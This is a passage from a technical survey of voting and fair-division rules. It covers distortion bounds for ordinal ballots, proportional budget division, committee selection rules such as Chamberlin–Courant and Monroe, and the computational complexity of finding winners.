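| Sum | a 100% | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Nash product | a 45.7%, b 28.6%, c 25.7% | 3.2 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Leximin | b 40%, c 60% | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

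Unless there is a tie, the sum rule gives everything to the option with the highest total score, so the mother hears only the music she likes least. Dividing the time in proportion to the Borda totals would be a poor compromise, because d would get 10% even though everyone prefers c to d.

Leximin protects individuals, while the Nash product also accounts for group size. If nine voters prefer a to b and one prefers b to a, leximin splits the budget equally, but the Nash product gives 90% to a. Airiau and colleagues prove that, under the Nash product with a score of 0 for last place, no group of voters could take its proportional share of the budget and spend it in a way that makes some members better off and none worse off under every set of utilities that fits their rankings.

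The proof is short. Let uᵢ be voter i's satisfaction under the product rule and sᵢ(x) the score that i gives to project x. For every project x,

Σ sᵢ(x)/uᵢ ≤ n, summed over all voters,

since otherwise moving money to x would raise the product. Suppose a group of k voters spends k/n of the budget in its own way, which gives voter i a satisfaction of vᵢ. Averaging the inequality over this spending shows that the ratios vᵢ/uᵢ add up to at most k. But if no member of the group lost and at least one gained, the k members' ratios alone would add up to more than k. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022) points out that no rule based on rankings can guarantee a stronger version, in which no group has such an objection under any utilities that fit the rankings.

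The zero point of the scores affects the division of a budget differently from the division of separate goods. Budget shares add up to 1, so raising every score by the same amount raises every voter's average equally. This does not change the outcome of the sum and leximin rules, but it can change the outcome of the product rule. If two voters prefer *a* to *b* and one prefers *b* to *a*, the product rule with scores of 1 and 0 gives *a* two thirds of the budget. With scores of 2 and 1, it gives *a* the whole budget and no longer protects the minority.

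The product rule can also reduce a project's share when a voter ranks it higher. In an example with six voters and three projects, one voter moves c from last place to second, and c's share falls from 2.4% to zero. With plurality scores, the rule gives each project its share of first places, so no voter can gain by submitting a false ranking. By a theorem of Gibbard's, no other efficient rule that treats voters equally has this property. But plurality scores would give b no time on the family's journey, although four of the five passengers rank it second.

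Some of these problems occur even without rank scores. *Approximately Fair and Population Consistent Budget Division via Simple Payment Schemes* (2024) examines the product rule with approval ballots, and the rule violates monotonicity there too. A project can have the largest share in each of two separate votes but receive a smaller share when the two electorates merge.

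## How well rank scores stand in for unknown utilities

Ann and Ben both rank three sport classes a, b, c, and classes a and b have one free place each. With Borda scores of 2, 1 and 0, the total is 3 points whoever gets a. But if Ann's utilities, the actual values of the classes to her, are 10, 9 and 0, while Ben's are 10, 1 and 0, then Ben should get a, for a total utility of 19 instead of 11. Borda scores don't reflect this difference because they fall by the same amount from each rank to the next. If Ann's utilities were 100 times larger, the gaps between them would keep their proportions, but she should then get a, for a total of 1,001 instead of 910. Borda scores don't reflect this either, because they put everyone on the same scale.

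The assumption of a common scale is harder to check than the assumption of equal steps. We could learn from Ann's choices between gambles how her step from a to b compares with her step from b to c, but multiplying all her utilities by 100 would not change those choices. Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues concede in *Optimal social choice functions* (2015) that utility theory therefore gives little basis for comparing one person's utilities with another's. They think the comparison is still reasonable in settings such as product recommendation, where the aim is efficiency.

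Baumeister and colleagues call the gap between their scores and real utilities "the price to pay for defining rules from an ordinal input", and say that anyone who wants to maximise actual welfare must ask people for numbers. This is reasonable, but it leaves open how large the gap is. Benadè, Procaccia and colleagues point out in *Preference Elicitation For Participatory Budgeting* that if everyone's utilities followed one known scoring vector, a ranking would reveal them completely. There would then be no gap. Methods that never compare people's utilities also have a drawback. If an arbitrator sets prices and lets agents with equal budgets buy goods, for example, total welfare may be lower.

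### Distortion

Procaccia and Rosenschein proposed a measure of the loss in 2006. The distortion of a voting rule is the largest possible value of

total utility of the best alternative / total utility of the alternative the rule chooses,

over all rankings and all utilities that fit them. Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021), in *Distortion in Social Choice Problems*, give a simple example. Half of n voters prefer a to b, the other half prefer b to a, and a wins the tie. Perhaps a's supporters are almost indifferent, with a utility of about 1/2 for each option, while b's supporters have utilities of 1 for b and 0 for a. Then a has a total of about n/4 and b has 3n/4, so the rule gets only a third of what was possible.

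If utilities could be any size, one voter might care a million times more than the rest, and no rule that uses only rankings could limit the loss. Most of this research therefore assumes unit-sum utilities, which are nonnegative and add up to 1 for each voter. According to *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* (2023), this is equivalent to rescaling everyone's utilities before adding them. With rescaling, class a goes to Ben even when everything matters a hundred times as much to Ann. The assumption is a convention for giving people equal weight, so it does not solve the problem of comparing their utilities.

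Even with unit-sum utilities, Borda's distortion is unbounded. Suppose half of n voters rank four candidates a, b, c, d and the other half rank them d, b, c, a. Borda elects b, which averages 2 points per voter against 1.5 for a and d. If each voter has utility 1 for their first choice and 0 for the rest, b has a total utility of 0, while a and d each have n/2.

Plurality has a finite distortion. Its winner has at least n/m first places, and a first choice is worth at least 1/m, so the winner's total utility is at least n/m². No candidate's total can exceed n, so the distortion is at most m². *Subset Selection Via Implicit Utilitarian Voting* (Caragiannis, Nath and colleagues, 2017) proves that no deterministic rule based on rankings can achieve a lower order of growth. With ten candidates, plurality guarantees only a hundredth of the best total. Plurality does well on this test because unit-sum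 utilities guarantee a positive value for a first choice but not for any other, so the result doesn't show that plurality measures satisfaction better than Borda.

Randomised rules can give a much better guarantee on average. One rule from Boutilier and colleagues picks a candidate uniformly at random half the time, and otherwise picks one with probability proportional to its harmonic score (1 point for each first place, 1/2 for each second, 1/3 for each third and so on). Its distortion grows no faster than √m · log m, and no randomised rule based on rankings can do better than order √m.

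The bounds also improve if utilities have more structure. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) assumes that utilities depend linearly on d features of the candidates. Plurality's distortion is then of order d times the smaller of the number of voters and the number of candidates. This is far below m² when a few features describe many candidates.

### Committees and thresholds

The same problem arises in committee selection. Suppose six voters, each with a different first choice, fill two seats from eight candidates. Three rank b second and c third, and the other three rank c second and b third. Chamberlin–Courant elects {b, c} with 36 points, because replacing either member with someone's first choice lowers the total to 35 at most. Monroe's rule and k-Borda also elect {b, c}. If the voters value only their first choices, this committee is worth nothing to them, while any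 two of the first choices would satisfy two voters.

Caragiannis and colleagues assume that a voter's utility for a committee is her utility for its best member. They show that a committee has unbounded distortion whenever nobody ranks any of its members first. Electing the k candidates that the most voters rank first keeps the distortion to at most 1 + m(m − k)/k, which is 25 in this example.

They also measure regret, which is the difference per voter between the best possible total utility and the total achieved. No deterministic rule can guarantee a regret below 1/2 when the committee includes at most half the candidates. But in their simulations with 8 voters and 10 candidates, average regret was generally below 0.1, so the worst case is a poor guide to elections like those simulated. Borda did well at choosing one winner and less well at choosing several.

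A little information about intensity can be more useful than a full ranking. Suppose each voter imagines dividing one point among the candidates and reports which of them would get at least a tenth. In *The Distortion of Threshold Approval Multiwinner Voting*, Latifian, Nilipour and Voudouris (2026) study ballots with t such thresholds and prove that, with m candidates, a deterministic rule can achieve distortion of at most 2(2m)^(1/t). This holds for any committee size and whether voters care about all the members or only the best one. With 100 candidates and three thresholds, the bound is about 12. For one winner and unit-sum utilities, the best possible distortion grows as follows.

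| What each voter reports | Deterministic rules | Randomised rules |
|---|---|---|
| A full ranking | m² | √m |
| One threshold | m | √m |
| t thresholds | m^(1/t) | m^(1/(t+1)) |

Thresholds require voters to think about their utilities on a common scale, which is the effort that rankings are supposed to spare them.

### Noisy rankings and distances

Borda fails in the four-candidate election because the voters all put b second, even though they are indifferent between b, c and their last choice. If they ordered these three at random, each candidate would average 1 point per ballot from those positions. Candidates a and d would then average 2 points per voter and b only 1, so Borda would elect one of the two best candidates.

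Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, turn this idea into a theorem. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a voter whose utility for x exceeds her utility for y by d ranks x above y with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)). A larger β means less noise. In large elections, Borda's distortion is at most

β(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)),

however many candidates there are. At β = 5, this is about 5.1, whereas plurality's distortion with 100 candidates can be close to 49. Noise helps because weak preferences partly cancel out across voters and strong ones do not, so Borda totals start to reflect intensity. As β grows, the bound rises without limit, in line with the older result. It also assumes that every voter has the same β. If some voters are more careful than others, their ballots will make their preferences look stronger.

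Another line of work replaces utilities with distances, for example between voters' and candidates' political positions, and tries to minimise the total distance to the winner. The best deterministic rule has a distortion of 3. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (2026) cites an improvement to 2.1441 for randomised rules. Positional rules do worse, since the distortion of each grows at least as fast as √(log m), and Borda's can grow in proportion to m. However, *On the Distortion of Voting with Multiple Representative Candidates* (Cheng and Dughmi, 2017) shows that Borda's expected distortion stays below a constant if the candidates are a random sample of the voters. Distances provide a common scale only if a given distance is equally bad for everyone.

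### When equal steps are right on average

Boutilier and colleagues also ask which rule gives the highest expected total utility. They assume that each agent's utilities come independently from the same distribution, which treats all alternatives alike. An alternative in place i then has the same expected utility for every agent, so the best rule is a scoring rule that uses this expected utility as the points for place i.

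If utilities are spread uniformly over an interval, the rule is exactly Borda. With four alternatives and utilities between 0 and 1, the expected utilities from first rank to last are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. This is a better argument for equal steps than Borda's appeal to ignorance, because its assumption about the utilities is explicit. Similarly, Pivato (2016) concludes in *Asymptotic utilitarianism in scoring rules* that in large populations, Borda very probably chooses the alternative with the highest total utility if utilities satisfy certain statistical regularities.

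The calculation also works for assignments and for Chamberlin–Courant, where each agent's utility depends on the rank of a single alternative. It works for dividing goods under the sum rule if utilities are additive. The expected values are then proportional to m, m − 1, …, 1, which supports giving the last good 1 point instead of 0. The calculation does not work for the egalitarian rules, because the expected utility of the worst-off agent is generally lower than the lowest of the agents' expected utilities.

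Other distributions give different steps between scores. If most utilities are small and a few are large, as in an exponential distribution, the expected gap between first and second place is twice the gap between second and third. *The Distortion of Binomial Voting Defies Expectation* (Gonczarowski, Kehne and colleagues, 2023) proposes binomial voting, which can be used when the distribution is unknown. Each place's score is proportional to the probability that an alternative in that place is worth at least the median of the distribution. With four alternatives, the scores are 15, 11, 5 and 1, so the largest step is in the middle. For any distribution between 0 and 1 with median ν, the rule achieves at least ν/2 of the best expected total utility, which guarantees only a quarter when the median is 1/2.

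All these results assume that people's utilities come from the same distribution. If Ann belongs to a group that cares more about sport than Ben's group does, averages taken over everyone will be wrong for both.

### Fairness for every utility that fits the ranking

When agents divide goods, one can avoid choosing scores by requiring the division to be fair under all additive utilities that fit the rankings. Proportionality is a suitable test because it compares each agent's value for their bundle only with their own value for all the goods, so multiplying one agent's utilities by 100 does not change the result.

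Bundle X is certainly at least as good as Y if it has at least as many goods and its best good ranks at least as high as Y's best, its second-best at least as high as Y's second-best, and so on. Baumeister and colleagues call this approach cautious but not very decisive, because it leaves many bundles incomparable.

*Fair Allocation with Diminishing Differences* (Segal-Halevi, Hassidim and Aziz, 2017) shows how hard it is to guarantee proportionality from rankings alone. Suppose Alice ranks four goods 4, 3, 2, 1 from best to worst, and Bob ranks them 2, 3, 4, 1. No division is certain to be proportional, even though their tastes are nearly opposite. A guarantee would require giving each of them two goods, but whoever gets good 1 may consider it worthless and value the other three about equally, which would make their share only about a third.

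Requiring fairness under at least one set of utilities is too lenient. If both agents rank eight goods 8, 7, …, 1 from best to worst, then giving Alice 8, 7, 6 and 1 and Bob the rest meets this requirement, since Bob might care only about avoiding good 1.

### Diminishing differences

Segal-Halevi and colleagues make an intermediate assumption, that the difference in utility between neighbouring places never grows on the way down the ranking. For example, the step from first to second place is at least as large as the step from second to third. Agents' utilities may differ as long as each agent's utilities have this property. Borda scores are the limiting case, in which all the steps are equal. Lexicographic scores also satisfy the assumption, but binomial scores do not, because their middle steps are larger than the first.

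Borda scores also provide the test for comparing bundles. Bundle X is at least as good as Y under every utility function in the family exactly when two conditions hold:

- X contains at least as many goods as Y.
- For every k up to the size of Y, the k best goods in X have at least as many Borda points as the k best in Y.

Suppose an agent ranks eight goods, worth 8 points down to 1. The bundle {8, 5} passes the test against {7, 6} because its best good has at least as many points (8 ≥ 7), and so do its two best goods together (13 ≥ 13). The bundle {8, 4, 2} has a higher total than {7, 6}, 14 to 13, but fails because its two best goods have only 12 points. If utilities are the squares of the Borda scores, {7, 6} is better, by 85 to 84. A bundle needs at least as high a Borda total to pass, but even a higher total does not guarantee that it will.

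A division that is proportional under every utility function in the family exists exactly when the number of goods is a multiple of the number of agents and all agents have different first choices. Everyone must get the same number of goods because the family includes utilities that are almost equal for all goods, and everyone must get their first choice because it also includes utilities concentrated on that good. When both conditions hold, agents can reach such a division by picking goods in the same back-and-forth order that Darmann and Klamler use. In the four-good example, Alice gets 4 and 1 and Bob gets 2 and 3. This is proportional for Alice because her utility drops at least as much from 4 to 3 as from 2 to 1.

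In simulations with two agents, the weaker requirement increased the proportion of cases with a guaranteed fair division by 20% to 40%. When there were enough goods or the agents' tastes differed enough, the resulting divisions were almost always proportional under the simulated utilities, even though those utilities rarely had diminishing differences.

The assumption is plausible when people care most about getting a top choice, as doctors reportedly do when applying for internships, but implausible for chores, where avoiding the worst one may matter most. If two heirs both want the house above all, the method guarantees them nothing, whereas a scoring allocation rule still produces a division.

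### Incomplete rankings and minimax regret

So far the rankings have been complete. Lu and Boutilier, in *Multi-winner Social Choice with Incomplete Preferences*, choose a slate of K options when each voter has made only some comparisons. They use the Chamberlin–Courant score S with Borda points. For a slate A, they consider every rival slate W and every way v of completing the ballots, and find the largest possible loss:

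maximum regret of A = max over W and v of [S(W, v) − S(A, v)].

They then choose the slate for which this number is smallest.

Suppose there is one voter, one seat and four options, and the voter has said only that she prefers a to b. Choosing a could lose at most 2 points, if her full ranking is c, d, a, b. Choosing any other option could lose 3, so a is the safest choice. Since c is one of the options that could beat a by the most, the next question is whether she prefers a or c. The one she names becomes the choice, with a maximum regret of 1, because only d could still be better. Asking her to compare that option with d reduces the regret to zero. The order of the remaining options does not affect the choice, so there is no need to ask about it.

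With many voters, the possible losses add up across ballots. Finding the best slate is NP-hard, so Lu and Boutilier build one greedily, adding the option with the lowest maximum regret at each step. They then look for the comparison that could most reduce the remaining regret. The same method works for ballots that list only a voter's top choices, because such a list is equivalent to a set of comparisons.

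Regret here is measured in Borda points, not in the utilities that Caragiannis and colleagues use. Zero regret means complete rankings could not improve the slate's score, but the slate may still be poor if Borda points do not accurately reflect what voters want.

Lu and Boutilier tested the method on samples of 100 voters. When selecting three of ten kinds of sushi, it reached zero regret after about 20 comparisons per voter, while sorting all ten would take about 34. When selecting four of the nine candidates in the 2002 election in Dublin West, it took about 15 comparisons, while a full sort would take about 29. Regret was already close to zero after about 10 comparisons for sushi and 8 for the election, so a group that can accept a little regret, such as one choosing lunch, could stop there.

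## Exact computation: which rules are easy and which are hard

Complete rankings provide all the information needed to find the best committee, but the computation can still take far too long. The difficulty depends mainly on whether a candidate contributes the same number of points to every committee.

### Points that depend on the rest of the committee

k-Borda, SNTV and Bloc are easy because they give each candidate a separate score. Under Chamberlin–Courant, a candidate has no such score. In the six-voter election with five ballots a, b, c, d and one ballot d, c, b, a, candidate d adds 3 points to a committee that so far contains only a. It adds 2 points if the committee contains only b, and 1 point if it contains only c.

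With approval ballots, a small change to an easy rule can make it hard to compute. A Thiele rule gives a voter 1 point for the first committee member she approves, w₂ points for the second, w₃ for the third and so on, where the weights never increase. If every weight is 1, finding the winning committee only requires counting approvals. Sornat, Vassilevska Williams and Xu note in *Near-Tight Algorithms for the Chamberlin-Courant and Thiele Voting Rules* (2022) that all other Thiele rules are NP-hard.

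The proof for w₂ < 1 uses the Independent Set problem. In a town where three streets meet at every corner, the problem is to find K corners such that no street directly joins any two of them. The proof makes each corner a candidate and each street a voter who approves the corners at its two ends. Every candidate has three supporters, so K candidates earn at most 3K points. They earn all 3K only if no voter approves two of them, even if a second approved member is worth 0.99 points, so a committee reaches 3K exactly when its corners solve the problem. When the weights first drop below 1 at a later member, the proof adds dummy candidates.

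### A covering puzzle turned into an election

Procaccia, Rosenschein and Zohar (2007), in *On the complexity of achieving proportional representation*, prove that finding the winners under Chamberlin–Courant and Monroe is NP-hard with approval scores. Their proof uses Exact Cover by 3-Sets, a problem already known to be NP-hard. Given some points and a collection of three-point sets, the task is to decide whether one can choose sets that together contain every point exactly once. They translate this problem into an election, so that a fast way of finding the winners would also give a fast way of solving the problem.

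One example has six points and the sets a = {1, 2, 3}, b = {3, 4, 5} and c = {4, 5, 6}. In the translation, each point becomes a voter and each set becomes a candidate. A voter approves the candidates whose sets contain her point. The number of seats is a third of the number of points, so this example has two seats.

| Voters | Approve |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | a |
| 3 | a and b |
| 4 and 5 | b and c |
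| 6 | c |

A two-member committee satisfies a voter if the voter approves at least one member. Any two candidates have six approvals between them, so they can satisfy all six voters only if no voter approves both. A committee therefore satisfies everyone exactly when its members form an exact cover, as {a, c} does here. If c were {1, 5, 6} instead, any two of the sets would share a voter, and every committee would leave at least one voter unsatisfied. In a committee that satisfies everyone, each member represents exactly three voters, so the assignment also meets Monroe's condition, and the same proof covers both rules.

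The NP-hardness of Chamberlin–Courant with arbitrary dissatisfaction values already followed from that of a facility location problem, in which a city opens K facilities to minimise the total distance between residents and their nearest facility. Procaccia and colleagues show that Chamberlin–Courant stays hard when voters can only say yes or no to each candidate.

Betzler, Slinko and Uhlmann (2013), in *On the Computation of Fully Proportional Representation*, credit the proof for Chamberlin–Courant with Borda scores to Lu and Boutilier (2011). Padding the ballots in the covering puzzle also gives a short proof. Each voter ranks the candidates she approves first, then filler candidates created for her alone, and then everyone else. The example has nine approvals in total, so each voter gets nine fillers, which makes 57 candidates.

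The committee {a, c} now has a total dissatisfaction of at most 3, because only voters 3, 4 and 5 might have to accept a second choice. If the committee contains neither a candidate a voter approves nor one of her own fillers, her dissatisfaction is at least 10. A total below 9 is therefore possible only if every voter has one or the other. A filler can serve only one voter in this way and a set can serve only three, so two members can serve six voters only if both are sets and they do not overlap. So the best total is below 9 exactly when the puzzle has a solution. The same construction works for Monroe's rule, because each set in the cover represents three voters. The number of fillers grows only polynomially with the size of the puzzle, so the translation is fast.

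Betzler and colleagues prove that both rules are also NP-hard in their egalitarian versions, which judge a committee by its worst-off voter. With Borda scores, it is easy to check whether a Chamberlin–Courant committee of K members can give every voter their first choice, by counting the different first choices. But checking whether every voter can have their first or second choice is the same as Vertex Cover, the problem of placing K guards at street corners so that every street has a guard at one end or both. Each street becomes a voter, and the corners at its ends become her top two candidates.

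These proofs concern only the worst case, but Procaccia and colleagues argue that the worst case matters more for finding winners than for preventing manipulation. A voting rule must never take centuries to produce a result, even rarely, whereas a rule that is hard to manipulate only in rare cases offers little protection. The difficulty of finding winners is a serious objection to using either rule for a large parliament. It matters less to an airline choosing films, which can settle for a selection that is nearly the best.

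### Dividing goods for the worst-off agent

The rules for dividing goods are similarly split between easy and hard. The sum rule is easy because each good can be allocated separately. Under the minimum rule, the best allocation of a good depends on what else each agent receives. Baumeister and colleagues show that the minimum rule and leximin are both NP-hard with Borda, lexicographic and quasi-indifference scores. They also cite a proof by Darmann and Schauer that maximising the product of the agents' scores is NP-hard with Borda and lexicographic scores.

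The proof for Borda, which an anonymous reviewer contributed, uses the covering puzzle again. There is one agent for each of the sets a, b and c, and there are eight goods, the six points plus two prized goods, g and h. Every agent ranks g and h first, then the three goods in its own set, then the rest. With scores from 8 down to 1, g and h together score 8 + 7 = 15, and an agent's own set scores 6 + 5 + 4 = 15.

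Suppose all three agents must get at least 15 points. No single good is worth that much, so each agent needs at least two. With eight goods for three agents, at least one agent gets exactly two, and these must be g and h, because the next best pair is worth only 14. The other two agents must then each get their complete set, so their sets cannot overlap. With the original sets, all three reach 15 points if agent b gets g and h, agent a gets 1, 2 and 3, and agent c gets 4, 5 and 6. If agent c's set were {1, 5, 6}, no division would give everyone 15 points.

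Even checking whether a proposed division is optimal can be hard. Presenting a better division shows that it is not, but there may be no short proof that nothing better exists. For the minimum rule with lexicographic or quasi-indifference scores, Baumeister and colleagues prove that this question is coNP-complete. The class coNP contains the questions whose "no" answers can be checked quickly, and a fast method for any coNP-complete question would imply that P equals NP. For Borda scores, they prove that the question is in coNP but do not prove that it is coNP-complete.

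The minimum rule is easy to compute with t-approval scores, because standard network-flow methods can share out approved goods as evenly as possible. It is also easy with Borda scores when the number of agents is fixed. An algorithm can go through the goods one by one and record only which combinations of scores are reachable, since partial divisions that give the agents the same scores are interchangeable. With two agents and 40 goods, neither score can exceed 820, so there are at most 821² = 674,041 combinations to record, compared with more than a trillion divisions.

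This method relies on the scores being small. If any scoring vector is allowed, the minimum rule is NP-hard even for two agents with identical rankings, because the task is to split a list of numbers into two parts with totals as equal as possible. For example, scores of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 can be split into 7 + 3 and 5 + 4 + 1. The most equal split becomes hard to find when the numbers have many digits.

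### Matching voters to a fixed committee

Choosing the committee is the hard part of Chamberlin–Courant and Monroe. Once the members are known, Chamberlin–Courant assigns each voter to the member she ranks highest, which takes at most nK comparisons.

Monroe's rule also requires the groups to be equal in size. Monroe suggested assigning each voter to their favourite member and then moving voters out of groups that are too large, always choosing the move that reduces satisfaction the least. Procaccia and colleagues point out that this may never finish. Suppose three voters all find members 2 and 3 equally good and member 1 worse. Two voters are initially assigned to member 2 and one to member 3. The best move shifts a voter from 2 to 3 with no loss of satisfaction. Member 3 now has two voters, so the next move shifts one back. This repeats forever, and member 1 never gets a voter.

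Procaccia and colleagues instead treat the assignment as a transportation problem. Each voter is a warehouse with one unit to ship, each member is a shop that needs n/K units, rounded down, and the shipping cost is the voter's dissatisfaction with that member. An extra destination takes any voters left over, with a shipping cost equal to each voter's dissatisfaction with her favourite member. Network-flow algorithms find the plan with the least total dissatisfaction in polynomial time. They can move voters in chains, which matters because moving a voter directly from one group to another might add 5 points of dissatisfaction, while moving her to a third group and one of that group's voters to the second might add only 2.

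This version lets a popular member take all the leftover voters. Betzler and colleagues use a stricter definition that caps each group at n/K rounded up, and they solve that version with network flow too.

### An integer program for the whole problem

Potthoff and Brams computed exact winners by integer programming. In a standard form of such a program, xⱼ is 1 if candidate j wins a seat and 0 otherwise, and yᵢⱼ is 1 if j represents voter i and 0 otherwise. With posᵢ(j) for the place of j on voter i's ballot, the program for Borda scores is to

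maximise Σ (m − posᵢ(j)) · yᵢⱼ, summed over all voters i and candidates j,

subject to these conditions:

- Σⱼ xⱼ = K, so K candidates win seats.
- Σⱼ yᵢⱼ = 1 for every voter i, so each voter has one representative.
- yᵢⱼ ≤ xⱼ for every i and j, so only winners represent anyone.

This formulation is for the Chamberlin–Courant rule. Monroe's rule adds the condition that Σᵢ yᵢⱼ lies between ⌊n/K⌋ · xⱼ and ⌈n/K⌉ · xⱼ for every candidate j, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For the sport classes, the condition would be Σᵢ yᵢⱼ ≤ cap(j) · xⱼ, and at most K of the xⱼ could be 1.

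The program has nm + m variables, or 100,100 with 1,000 voters and 100 candidates. Only the 100 variables xⱼ need to be restricted to whole numbers, because once they are fixed, the rest is a transportation problem, which always has an optimal solution in whole numbers.

If the xⱼ could be fractions, the program would be a linear program, which computers can solve in polynomial time, but the answer might not be a committee. Suppose there are four candidates, two seats and six voters, each of whom approves a different pair of candidates. Any two winners leave out the voter who approves the other two, so at most five voters can be satisfied. A fractional solution elects half of each candidate and satisfies all six. A solver can then set x₁ to 0 in one case and 1 in another, and solve the fractional version of each. It keeps splitting cases this way and drops any case whose fractional total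 is no better than the total of a committee it has already found.

The number of cases can grow exponentially. Procaccia and colleagues see their hardness proof as partly justifying Potthoff and Brams's use of integer programming, which is a reasonable tool if no polynomial-time method exists. But they consider even the improved program, which Potthoff and Brams designed for large electorates, far too big when there are many candidates.

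### Few seats, candidates or voters

If the number of seats K is fixed, both rules can be computed in polynomial time by scoring every committee. There are at most mᴷ committees, and the matching methods above score each one quickly. With a hundred candidates, a computer can easily check all 161,700 committees of three, but there are trillions of committees of ten, too many for this to be practical.

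A better algorithm is unlikely to remove K from the exponent, because Betzler and colleagues prove that both rules are W[2]-hard in the number of seats. This holds with approval as well as Borda scores, and for the egalitarian versions too. They could not use the covering puzzle for this proof, because it has only three voters per seat, so an election with few seats also has few voters. They use a more general puzzle, in which a single candidate can satisfy any number of voters.

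Both rules are fixed-parameter tractable in the number of candidates, m, because there are at most 2ᵐ committees to check. With 20 candidates and 10 seats, there are only 184,756.

Chamberlin–Courant is also manageable when there are few voters. One can try every division of the voters into K groups and give each group the candidate that minimizes its total dissatisfaction. Ten voters can be divided into groups in only 115,975 ways, however many candidates there are. Sornat and colleagues cite two algorithms for n voters. Ignoring polynomial factors, one by Betzler and colleagues takes about nⁿ steps for any dissatisfaction function, and a later one by Gupta and colleagues takes about 2ⁿ for Borda scores.

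Borda scores also make computation easier when a nearly perfect committee exists. If total dissatisfaction is at most R, then at most R voters miss their first choice. An algorithm can try every possible set of such voters and every lower choice each of them might get, and elect the first choices of everyone else. This takes polynomial time for any fixed R, although the exponent grows with R. With approval scores, the covering puzzle makes the problem NP-hard even when R = 0.

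### Candidates on a line

Voters may also agree on how the candidates are arranged, for example from left to right. Their preferences are then single-peaked if each voter likes candidates less the farther they are from her favourite in either direction. For single-peaked preferences, Betzler and colleagues found polynomial-time algorithms for both the utilitarian and egalitarian versions of Chamberlin–Courant and for the egalitarian version of Monroe's rule. The utilitarian version of Monroe's rule remains NP-hard.

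For Chamberlin–Courant, Sornat and colleagues turn the problem into finding a path. Suppose the committee is built from left to right, and x is the rightmost member so far. The amount by which the next member, y, reduces total dissatisfaction depends only on x and y. If a voter prefers some earlier member to x, then her favourite candidate lies to the left of x, so she likes y no better than x, and adding y changes nothing for her. Every other voter is represented by x so far, so she only has to compare x with y.

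For example, suppose the candidates are in the order a, b, c, d, and five voters have these rankings: a > b > c > d; b > a > c > d; b > c > a > d; and d > c > b > a twice. The first row below gives the total Borda dissatisfaction when a candidate is the only committee member. The other rows give the change when a candidate joins to the right of the current rightmost member.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
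| As first member | 9 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| After a | – | −5 | −5 | −6 |
| After b | – | – | −2 | −4 |
| After c | – | – | – | −2 |

With two seats, the shortest path goes through b and d and has length 5 − 4 = 1. With three seats, it goes through a, b and d and has length 9 − 5 − 4 = 0, so everyone gets their first choice. Adding d after b reduces the length by 4 in both cases, although a is on the committee only in the second. Without single-peaked preferences, the table would need a row for every possible group of earlier members.

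The older algorithm by Betzler and colleagues takes about nm² operations. Sornat and colleagues improve on it by proving that two steps that partly overlap on the line never add more to the total than two steps where one lies inside the other. In the example, the steps from a to c and from b to d change the total by −9, while those from a to d and from b to c change it by −8. An algorithm can therefore ignore most steps and do only a little more work than reading the ballots. With 10,000 voters and 1,000 candidates, the ballots contain 10 million entries, while nm² is 10 billion. If at least one voter submits a ranking without ties, an algorithm can find the order of the candidates from the ballots in about nm operations, so it need not be known in advance.

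The method works for any dissatisfaction function that is single-peaked, so it doesn't depend on Borda's equal steps.

### Spoilers, trees and ordered voters

Real electorates seldom agree perfectly on a left-to-right order. Sornat and colleagues give the example of new politicians whom voters do not yet know how to place. If removing d such candidates makes the preferences single-peaked, the following algorithm finds a best Chamberlin–Courant committee:

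1. Choose a subset of the d newcomers and assume that exactly these win seats.
2. For each voter and each remaining candidate, replace the voter's dissatisfaction with that candidate by her dissatisfaction with her favourite elected newcomer, if that is lower.
3. Fill the remaining seats with the path method.
4. Repeat for every subset of newcomers and keep the best committee.

The second step uses the fact that a voter will never need a representative worse than one she already has. It flattens the outer parts of her preferences but cannot create a second peak, so the path method still works. There are at most 2ᵈ subsets, which means at most 1,024 runs for ten newcomers and about a million for twenty. Misra, Sonar and Vaidyanathan had already found an algorithm with this running time. Sornat and colleagues extend the approach to all Thiele rules by replacing the path with an integer program.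 The smallest group of candidates to remove is easy to find if voters submit strict rankings, but NP-hard to find if they submit approval ballots.

Candidates can also be arranged on a tree instead of a line, with preferences single-peaked along every path. Sornat and colleagues report that Chamberlin–Courant is then NP-hard again, even with Borda scores. A known algorithm is fast if the tree has few end points, but its running time has the number of end points as an exponent. This is roughly what one would expect, because a committee on a tree has no single last member to keep track of.

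Another approach orders the voters instead of the candidates. Preferences are single-crossing if the voters can be ordered so that, for any two candidates x and y, all those who prefer x are at one end and all those who prefer y are at the other. Skowron, Yu and colleagues (2013), in *The Complexity of Fully Proportional Representation for Single-Crossing Electorates*, prove that Chamberlin–Courant then has a best committee in which each member represents consecutive voters in this order.

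To see why, let z be the committee member whom the first voter in line likes least, and suppose z represents some voter v. The first voter prefers every other member to z, and v prefers z to all of them. Each of these comparisons has changed once between the first voter and v and cannot change back, so z also represents everyone after v. The same argument applies to the smaller election left after removing z and these voters. An algorithm can therefore build the committee block by block, storing the best result for the first i voters with t members chosen from the first voter's top j candidates. This takes polynomial time for any dissatisfaction function, whether the goal is to minimize total dissatisfaction or that of the worst-off voter.

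Monroe's rule remains NP-hard for single-crossing preferences, even with Borda dissatisfaction. Because the rule limits group sizes, it may have to assign a voter in the middle of one member's block to a different member, and in some elections no best assignment consists of unbroken blocks. Skowron and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for the egalitarian version if every candidate is some voter's first choice, which is plausible when candidates vote for themselves. They acknowledge that real elections are usually too noisy to be exactly single-crossing.

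### Running-time bounds that lost their support

Besides proving NP-hardness, researchers have studied how many steps an exact algorithm needs. Sornat and colleagues argued that no method could reduce the 2ᵈ in the step count of the algorithm for newcomers to something smaller, such as 1.9ᵈ, but their argument assumed a hypothesis that turned out to be false.

The hypotheses concern 3-SAT, the problem of setting n variables to true or false so that every condition in a list holds, where each condition involves at most three variables. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) states that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c > 0. The strong version (SETH) allows longer conditions and states that, as they get longer, no algorithm remains substantially faster than trying all 2ⁿ settings.

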